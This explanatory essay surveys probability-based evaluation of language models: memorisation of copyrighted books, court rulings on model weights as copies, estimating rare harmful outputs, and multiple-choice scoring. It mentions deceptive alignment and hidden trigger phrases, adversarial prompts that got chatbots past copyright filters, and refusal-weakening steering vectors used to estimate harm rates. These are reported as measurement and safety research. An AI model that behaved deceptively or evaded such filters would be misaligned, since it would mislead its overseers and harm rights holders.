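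The method uses beam search to find probable variants of a passage. At each step, it keeps the 20 most probable partial texts, along with their exact probabilities under top-k sampling. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the texts that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound on the probability of generating such a text, since the search may have dropped other close variants. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For one passage, the bound was 89% of an estimate based on 10,000 samples.

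This method raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from the model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that had zero probability of being reproduced exactly had a probability above 0.85 of being reproduced near-verbatim. Top-k sampling with k = 40 can never reproduce a passage exactly if even one of its tokens falls outside the 40 most likely, so a single unusual spelling could reduce the exact probability to zero.

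### When a probability counts as evidence

If a model is described as producing a probability distribution, whether it contains a passage depends on the probability threshold someone chooses. A model sampled without top-k or top-p could write any book, including one that nobody has written yet, so a probability above zero is not evidence of memorisation.

The probabilities of 50-token passages differ enormously, however. The table compares five cases from different models, so only the rough sizes matter. The last column gives log₂(1/p), the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out the passage among everything the model might write.

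| Passage of 50 tokens | Probability | Yes-or-no choices |
|---|---|---|
| Each token drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 10^−225 | about 750 |
| Ordinary prose with a perplexity of 12.38, as GPT-2 gave human web text | 10^−55 | about 180 |
| The highest threshold based on unseen books (explained below) | 10^−21 | about 70 |
| The threshold in the 2025 study of books | 10^−3 | about 10 |
| Hayes and colleagues' example | 0.162 | about 3 |

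In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues checked their threshold on books that the models couldn't have memorised. Llama 3.1 finished training before the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* came out. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of its roughly 62,000 windows reached a probability of even 10^−15. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers hadn't trained it on whole copyrighted books. In one book, it could complete only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. The threshold of 0.1% is therefore very conservative for passages of this length.

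Shorter passages are less reliable evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With greedy decoding, the model completed ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could have occurred simply because the text was predictable. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only unseen match involved text that was in the training data after all.

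The researchers propose always comparing the training text with similar unseen text, using the same prompts and decoding rule for both. A passage counts as memorised only if its probability is higher than predictability alone would explain. The comparison also accounts for prompts that reveal the answer. A chatbot asked to repeat a paragraph will usually do so, and OLMo 2 repeated unseen paragraphs as often as ones from its training data. An exact copy produced this way is therefore not evidence that the weights contain the paragraph.

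Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a later one by the same author. They paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Llama 3.1 was trained. They removed the later book's quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and took the highest remaining probability as the threshold for memorisation. Across four pairs of books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

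Each threshold depends on the most predictable passage in a single book, and another comparison might give a higher one. With prompts of 200 tokens or more, one passage from *Great Big Beautiful Life* reached a probability of 10^−16. But the finding doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. With a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* was still above it.

Nobody could extract most of these passages by sampling. By Hayes and colleagues' formula, a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10^−21 takes about 3 × 10^21 tries. At a thousand tries a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it is above the threshold and someone could extract it in a realistic number of tries. For the same model, a limit of 100,000 tries lowers the figure for *The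 Da Vinci Code* from 68.5% to 12.3%, and a lawyer could cite either figure.

### Whether a probability can be a copy

Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work. If a model's weights are a copy of a book, making and distributing the model may be illegal even if it never outputs any of the book's text. In November 2025, courts in Germany and England reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work.

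The Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced in its answers. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion, an image model, was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out that the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence, so the disagreement may be partly about facts.

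Neither ruling is final. Lemley and Cooper report that the Munich decision is under appeal, and according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was about to take its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The Munich court has since repeated its view. ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reported on 31 July that GEMA, the German music rights society that also brought the lyrics case, had won against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that a model copies a song if someone can extract the original from it, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file.

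US courts haven't yet decided whether a model can be a copy in this sense. Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist who also worked on the studies of memorised books, tried to work out how courts would rule. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits but had no clients when the article appeared. The US Copyright Act requires a copy to be fixed in a material object, stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine if necessary. A file of ones and zeros qualifies, but earlier cases seldom involved a file that produces the work only on some attempts.

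Lemley and Cooper place language models between JPEG files and Microsoft Word. A JPEG file leaves out some details of a photograph but displays the same picture every time, so it is an imperfect copy. Word can produce any novel, but only if the user types it in, so nobody would say that Word contains the novel.

One argument against saying that a model contains a copy of a book treats the model as a huge decision tree, with a branch for each possible next token. Suppose the model produces an infringing passage once in 1,000 tries. No computer could store every text in the tree, so the other 999 texts were not stored in the model, which generated them token by token. If that is true of them, it seems wrong to say that the infringing text was stored.

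Lemley and Cooper also answer this argument. The memorised passage has a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other texts might have one in 100 million. Another 1,000 tries would probably produce the same passage again, along with 999 new texts.

The reply is the stronger argument on the facts. The decision tree shows that a model doesn't store every text it could write, but the measurements distinguish memorised passages from those that are only possible. The comparison with Word fits ordinary prose, where singling out a passage takes about 180 yes-or-no choices, but it fits a passage with a probability of one in 1,000 much less well, because about ten choices are enough and the model supplies the rest. Whether that makes the weights a copy is still a legal question, since the Act doesn't specify how much effort retrieving a work may take.

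Lemley and Cooper tentatively propose a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Llama 3.1 70B would then contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. A model would probably not contain a copy of a work that takes thousands of attempts to extract, even if it has memorised the work in the technical sense.

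They support the first example by saying that the extraction probabilities are above 95% throughout the *Harry Potter* book. That seems too high for 50-token prompts, since in the 2025 study only 43% of the book had an extraction probability of at least 50% with prompts of that length. The book generated by the beam search is better evidence for their conclusion.

### Doubts about the functional answer

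One difficulty is that the effort needed to extract a passage depends on the decoding rule. A passage that sampling produces once in 1,000 tries may come out every time with beam search, if all the alternatives are less probable. Under the functional answer, a model could therefore become a copy of a book because someone invented a better search method, even though its weights hadn't changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with the model, the work and the state of extraction research.

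They also dislike the consequences of saying that a model contains copies of books. Each download of an open model would make another copy of every book it contains. In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had been downloaded a million times, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. A court could even order a model destroyed, and developers have no reliable way to remove a single book from it.

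A model that contains a copy might still be legal under fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Lemley and Cooper think that many of the arguments for allowing training on copyrighted books also apply to what the model retains. Two US district courts accepted such arguments in 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. A third rejected Ross's fair use defence for using Thomson Reuters' material to train a competing legal research tool. An appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

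Lemley and Cooper would prefer a law based only on what a model writes, which would amount to adopting the token description. Courts can already deal with written output separately. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports on a case about Gemini in which an adviser to the EU's top court took the view that Google may have to answer for replies that infringe copyright.

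Written output, however, is an imperfect test of what the weights contain, because companies usually run their models behind filters that can block copyrighted text before it reaches the user. If a company put a perfect filter on Llama 3.1 70B to stop every passage from *Harry Potter*, its users would never see the book, but the network would still give the same probabilities to the same words. Anyone with the weights could run the model without the filter and get the book back.

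Real filters are imperfect. Lemley and Cooper describe experiments in which Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues extracted long stretches of copyrighted books from commercial chatbots despite their filters. This required adversarial prompts for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Further training can also make a chatbot reproduce books it otherwise wouldn't, even when the new training text consists of different books.

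A good filter could still matter in court. Lemley and Cooper suggest that judges might treat a copy that users can't practically reach as too trivial to infringe, though this would extend current law. This would help companies that keep their weights private. A developer that publishes its weights can't make anyone use a filter, so two companies with identical models could be in different legal positions.

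## Outputs too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of harmful reply once in a million times. A test of 1,000 replies has about a 0.1% chance of containing at least one (1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000). *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At one in a million, that would mean about 2,500 harmful replies daily.

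If a test of n replies finds no cases of a behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A behaviour with rate p is absent from n replies with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5% when np is about 3. A clean test of 1,000 replies therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.3%, or three million cases in a billion replies. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean replies, and a person or program would have to check each one.

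The rule of three uses only replies the model has written, each of which either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The model's probabilities also cover replies that nobody has seen it write.

### Two sources of chance

A rare reply can come from a rare prompt or from an unlikely draw of tokens. Let q(x) be the probability that the reply to prompt x shows the behaviour, and let P(x) be the probability that the next user sends x. The overall rate is the average of q over the prompts that arrive:

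rate = Σ P(x) q(x)

Two models can show a behaviour at the same overall rate of one reply in a million for different reasons. In the first, one prompt in a million always triggers the behaviour and the rest never do. In the second, every prompt triggers it with a probability of one in a million. Sampling a million replies to one ordinary prompt would never show the behaviour in the first model, but would have a 63% chance of showing it at least once in the second.

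Greedy decoding removes the second source of chance because it makes q(x) either 0 or 1. The second model would then probably never misbehave, while the first would misbehave as often as before.

The model and its decoding rule determine q(x), but P(x) depends on the users and can change after the test.

### What the probabilities add

If the behaviour is a single next token, one run of the network is enough to measure its probability. The next-token distribution lists that probability whether it is 98% or one in a billion.

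Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) show in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this also works for a token that could appear anywhere in a reply. They sample a reply and, at every step until the token appears, record the probability that it would come next. The sum of these probabilities, averaged over many replies, is exactly the probability that the token appears. If the recorded probabilities in a three-token reply are 1, 4 and 1 in a billion, the reply contributes 6 in a billion to the average, although the token was never drawn.

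This method had a standard error under 1% for the rarest tokens studied in 50-token replies from GPT-2 Small. Counting appearances would take about 10^11 replies to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event with a standard error of 10%.

Most behaviours that worry developers are much harder to measure, because a model can insult someone or give dangerous advice in many different ways. As with near-verbatim copies of a book passage, the probability of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that show it. The outcome distribution consists of one such sum for each possible outcome. GPT-2 Small can write about 10^47 different texts of ten tokens, which is too many to check, and the probability of one known sentence gives only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour.

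Something also has to decide which texts count, usually another model acting as a judge, and that model needs a written text as input.

### Rare prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied a simplified version of the problem, which they call low-probability estimation. ARC wrote in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that it hoped such methods could help prevent the worst behaviour of AI systems, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. A prompt that sets off such behaviour might be very rare in tests and more common afterwards.

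Wu and Hilton studied tiny transformers with one, two or four layers, using prompts made of tokens drawn independently from eight distributions. They wanted to estimate the probability that a model's next token would be a particular one they had chosen. The models decoded greedily, so only the prompt was random. To learn the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts. They then tested how well methods that needed less computation could estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

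One group of methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from an altered distribution that triggers the event more often and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts but one in five altered ones. Each appearance then counts as 0.000001/0.2, or 0.000005, instead of 1. If 200 of 1,000 altered prompts contain the trigger, the estimate is 200 × 0.000005/1,000, or one in a million, which matches its frequency in ordinary prompts. Finding a good alteration is difficult. Wu and Hilton searched for one partly by using gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the target's logit.

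The other group, activation extrapolation, collects the hidden states that ordinary prompts produce and estimates how often such states would make the target token the most probable, without looking for triggers. The most successful version splits each state into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines parts from different prompts, so 1,000 real states yield a million artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

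Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. That ranking partly depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their error measure was infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which someone estimating an unknown risk wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using an error measure that needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no trigger and returned zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Before a release, an estimate of zero is more dangerous than an overestimate because it looks like proof of safety.

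Parulekar and Liu's method also works on hidden states, but approaches the event in stages. If a tenth of the states pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a stricter one, and so on for six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. When over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer one. Activation extrapolation did best when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Both methods can count hidden states that no prompt would produce.

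### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for both sources of chance and work with commercial models. They measure q(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for each prompt in a test, then use the highest values to forecast how high q(x) will get in a much larger set of prompts.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, −ln(−ln q) for the worst prompt rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test and the last two from extending the line. Each tenfold increase in prompts halves −ln q.

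| Number of prompts | −ln q for the worst prompt | Probability of the behaviour for that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

If the testers had sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But the probabilities show that a set of 100,000 prompts is likely to include one that often produces a bad reply.

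For their main experiments, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They measured the probability that four Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. When they used a test of 900 prompts to make forecasts for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the worst ones, were too low 72% of the time.

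Using a single sentence made q(x) easy to compute but left out every other wording. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The highest values often still followed a line, and the forecasts remained accurate. This version needs only the model's written replies, but it can't distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero.

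Small probabilities can also add up even when no single prompt is likely to produce the behaviour. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one reply shows it is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from tests of 1,000 prompts, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. It also assumes that worse prompts can be predicted from the worst ones in the test. ARC has in mind failures like the secret trigger phrase in the first model above, which would break this assumption because the other prompts might show no trace of it.

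### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Several methods published in 2026 hold the prompt fixed and estimate q(x) itself. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how much can be missed by checking only a single reply. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and used a judge model to check for harmful replies.

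| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge can inflate the figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of requests even if the model never wrote any. The low figure for Olmo shows that the judge didn't make mistakes that often on Olmo's replies, but some of the cases in the table may still be false alarms.

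Angell and colleagues avoid sampling 10,000 replies each time by applying importance sampling to replies instead of prompts. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding to its internal states a vector that weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample replies from this version, use the judge to read the text, and weight each harmful reply by p(y)/u(y), where p(y) is the reply's probability under the original model and u(y) its probability under the unsafe one. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

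An unsafe version of a model can give a misleading estimate if it misbehaves differently from the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on LessWrong, describes a related method that mixes a model with an unsafe version of it and extrapolates back to the original. A commenter objects that the unsafe version might tend to use the insult "numbskull" while the original is more likely to say "buffoon". Mixing in more of the unsafe version would then make "numbskull" more common without showing how often the original says "buffoon", so the estimated rate of insults would be far too low.

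Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the altered model with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training. Most of the events were appearances of chosen tokens, because the researchers could check those against the exact method described earlier, but no comparable check exists for harmful advice.

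Liu and colleagues generate many replies in parallel with the original model rather than an altered one. They pause at intervals and group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They then copy replies in the groups that seem riskier and drop some from the crowded ones. Suppose six of eight unfinished replies look harmless and two look risky, and each carries a weight of 1/8. The method might continue with four of each, giving each harmless one a weight of 3/16 and each risky one 1/16. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is right on average however poor the grouping is.

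The gains so far are modest. In a very small model, where a toxic story had a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version of the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and single estimates were typically off by more than the probability itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method came closer to the reference values than Angell and colleagues' method did, but the harmful replies in the reported comparison had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that 1,000 ordinary samples would usually include them.

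| Work | What varies | Largest models tested | Rarest events with a reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | Four layers | About 10^−9 |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompt and reply | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Worst of 90,000 prompts |
| Angell and colleagues | Reply | Phi-4 | About 10^−4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Reply | 2.6 billion parameters | About 10^−9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Reply | 8 billion parameters | About 10^−5, in a much smaller model |

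Researchers can measure probabilities near one in a billion in small models, if the event is as simple as a token appearing. For harmful replies from models that people actually use, reliable checks only go down to probabilities of around one in 10,000. These methods, apart from the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, need access to the model's internal states or weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

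An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. They therefore combined the two sources of chance, the choice of prompt and the sampling of the reply, as Jones and colleagues had, and used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but all the prompts were single requests. In a conversation, each new prompt depends partly on the model's last reply, so the two sources of chance are not independent. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user as well, but have not yet tried it.

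## Multiple-choice tests scored by probability or by written answer

In 2023, users of a public ranking of open language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. On MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, Meta had reported about 64%, and the ranking showed 48.8%. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, which ran the ranking, traced the gap to the scoring programs. The programs used slightly different prompts and, more importantly, counted different things as the model's answer.

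### Three ways to score a question

One method runs the network once on the question and its options, then checks which of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the most probable next token is the word "Zygote", but the model's answer still counts as correct because the right letter is more probable than the other three.

A second method compares the probabilities of full answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each option and picks the option with the highest product. The third method scores a reply that the model writes, and a model that wrote "Zygote" would get no point.

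| Model | Written letter | Letter probabilities | Full-answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9% | 35.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

The first two columns are close because each prompt contained five solved examples, which encourage a model to reply with a letter. If the most probable token is a letter, greedy decoding writes the letter that comparing probabilities selects. Full-answer scoring moved Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B. It also raised the score of GPT-NeoX-20B, which did no better than guessing when it had to choose a letter. Perhaps that model could recognise a plausible answer but not connect it with its letter.

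### Several wordings of one answer

Full-answer scoring measures the probability of one wording, but people usually care about the answer whatever its wording. The probability of an answer is part of the outcome distribution. For a prompt x and an answer y, Wagner and Abend define it as

P(y | x) = Σ p(w | x), summed over all texts w that express y

For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the probability of the answer France is the total probability of all continuations that mean France.

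The most probable text can belong to a less probable answer. Suppose someone asks a model for the most populous country in North America, and the string distribution is as follows:

| Text | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.30 | Canada |
| USA | 0.22 | United States |
| United States | 0.20 | United States |
| America | 0.13 | United States |
| All other texts | 0.15 | Something else |

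"Canada" is the most probable single wording, but the United States is the most probable answer, with a total probability of 0.55 across its different wordings. Sampling would therefore give the right answer more often than not, but a test that compared the probabilities of "USA" and "Canada" would mark the model wrong. The 0.55 is the probability that the model writes this answer, and whether such a number is also evidence about the world is a separate question.

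Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the answer to the population question, but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one. Their remedy divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.0001 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral phrase, while "Canada" has 0.30 and 0.01. The ratios are 100 and 30, so the method picks "U.S. of A." With the largest GPT-3, the method raised accuracy on a set of elementary science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues.

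Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition between wordings had hidden much of what the models could do. They checked this by reversing the questions in a test of causes and effects. They measured how probable "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" each made the closing of the bar, rather than how probable each was as a continuation of "The bar closed because". The scored text is the same for both options, which removes the competition between wordings. If that competition had been the main problem, uncorrected scores should have risen. They rose for four of the eight model sizes, fell for three and stayed the same for one. This supports the conclusion only weakly, although the reversed sentences were also less natural.

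Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to tell when competition can't change the result. If the two leading options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, all other texts together have at most 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to other wordings of the second option, its total would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. In the North America example, the gap between "Canada" and "USA" is 0.08 and the other texts have 0.48, so competition could change the result.

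Listing the options in the prompt largely removes the problem, because the model tends to use the listed wordings. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. But listing the options didn't always improve accuracy. OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3, which lacked such training, did best without them. On MMLU, showing models the options without the question raised the options' total probability from about 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only three more points but raised accuracy by about twelve points. The models mostly used the options to work out what form an answer should take, and the question helped them choose an answer.

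### Long answers and different tokens

Full-answer scoring also disadvantages long options. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has seven tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The products are 0.25 and 0.21, so the short option scores higher, although each token of the long one is more probable.

A common correction divides the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens, which amounts to comparing 0.5 with 0.8, so the long option wins. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 77.2% but lowered it on a set of easy science questions from 73.5% to 67.0%. The corrected number is no longer the probability that the model will write the answer.

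Even a single wording can be split into tokens in more than one way, and each split has its own probability. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the model could also write "Tok", "en" and "s". Strictly, the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 ways to split "Tokens" and found that the standard one had 99.6% of the total probability.

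A model sometimes gives a non-standard split of a word into tokens a higher probability than the standard one. Gemma put 52% of the total probability of "tongueless" on the split "tongue" and "less", and 47% on the standard split. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the standard split had only 0.04%.

Geh and colleagues proved that computing a text's exact probability, summed over every way of cutting it into tokens, is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. They estimated the sum by sampling instead, and the estimates were usually close to the probability of the standard cut alone. Scoring multiple-choice tests with these estimates still raised accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 30.8% to 33.1% for Llama 2 on the elementary science questions. The gains appeared while the estimates were still rough, so they don't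 show that the standard probabilities were wrong. Geh and colleagues suggest that the unusual cuts carry some extra information about the answer.

### When the reply doesn't start with a letter

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters avoids the problems of wording and length, since each letter is one token. But this method assumes that the reply begins with the letter, and a chat model may begin with "Sure" or a refusal.

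Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "C" with 0.05, "A" with 0.03 and something else with 0.02. After "Sure", the model answers A 80% of the time and C 20%. Letter scoring records C, because 0.05 is more than 0.03. In the outcome distribution, A has probability 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.75 and C has 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.23. The letter probabilities are accurate, but they cover only the few replies that start with a letter.

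Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable letter differs from the option it chooses in its written reply. They asked six chat models 414 questions from opinion surveys, ten times each, with the options in a different order each time. To read the replies, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples, and it was right 99% of the time. The two answers differed on 66.2% of the questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much but not all of the disagreement.

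On MMLU, the smallest Llama 2 scored 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by letter probability. Although the scores differed by only six points, the two methods gave different answers to 51.4% of the questions. The model refused all the questions in the subject "moral scenarios", so its written score there was zero, but letter scoring still recorded an answer to each one. Letter scoring may better measure what the model could answer, but a user would have received only refusals.

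Letter probabilities were also more sensitive to changes in the prompt. When the prompt included the sample answer "Answer: C", letter scoring chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, while the written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, written answers changed less when the options were reordered. For the smallest Llama 2, this is partly because it refused to answer about half the questions, and repeated refusals count as consistent. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found written answers more robust to other changes in the question too, except in Mistral, where the two methods mostly agreed and were about equally robust.

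### Asking for a judgement and measuring one

A model's probabilities can be a better guide to what it has learned than its written answer. After "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is", or ask the model which word is more likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested both approaches on three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI.

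The tasks were to predict the last word of 606 texts, to choose the more plausible ending for 395 sentences, and to tell good grammar from bad in 735 pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Two tasks used the grammar pairs, one with questions that presented each sentence alone and the other with questions that presented both together. Measuring probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case. The two approaches agreed less as the questions became less like plain word prediction.

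Hu and Levy scored the questions by probability as well, for example by comparing "Yes" with "No", so sampling and misread replies can't explain the difference. Both methods use the network's distribution, but after different texts, and the distribution after a question about a sentence need not agree with the probability of the sentence itself. Hu and Levy warn that a model's wrong answers about grammar don't prove that it lacks grammatical knowledge. Other researchers had drawn such conclusions from GPT-3's and ChatGPT's answers.

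For factual questions and larger models, the advantage reverses. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 open models on about 89,000 multiple-choice questions in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They had another model turn every option into a statement, so the question about Paris would become statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy". They then checked whether each tested model gave the true statement the lowest perplexity, without showing it the question or the other options.

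Small models often did better when scored by the perplexity of statements than when they had to write an answer. As models got larger, their written answers improved sharply and their statement scores only slowly, so large models did much better with written answers. With instruction training, written answers overtook statement scores at smaller model sizes. The two lowest perplexities for a question were usually almost equal. This may be why the results differ from Hu and Levy's, since bad grammar makes a sentence improbable but a false statement can be as probable as a true one.

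Bondielli and colleagues also scored the options in the usual way, after a prompt containing the question and all the options. Across 51 models, these scores rose with model size about as steeply as the scores for written answers. The older LLaMA results fit this pattern less well, since the written score rose by 30 points from the smallest model to the largest and the full-answer score by only 15. The content of the prompt matters as much as whether the score comes from probabilities or text.

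### Models that reason before answering

The choice of method still matters for newer models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% on 1,000 MMLU questions by written answer and 75.8% by letter probabilities after a plain prompt with five examples. When the program put the question in the model's chat format and compared letter probabilities at the start of the reply, the score was 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no fixed adjustment can correct for it.

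Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, and the first token of that chain is weak evidence of what the answer will be. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment that forced models to start their solutions with less probable tokens. Gemma4-31B gave nearly all the probability to one first token, yet it was right almost as often when it had to start with others. The first token mattered more in a model that had only been pretrained, where accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most probable token to 55.3% with the twentieth most probable.

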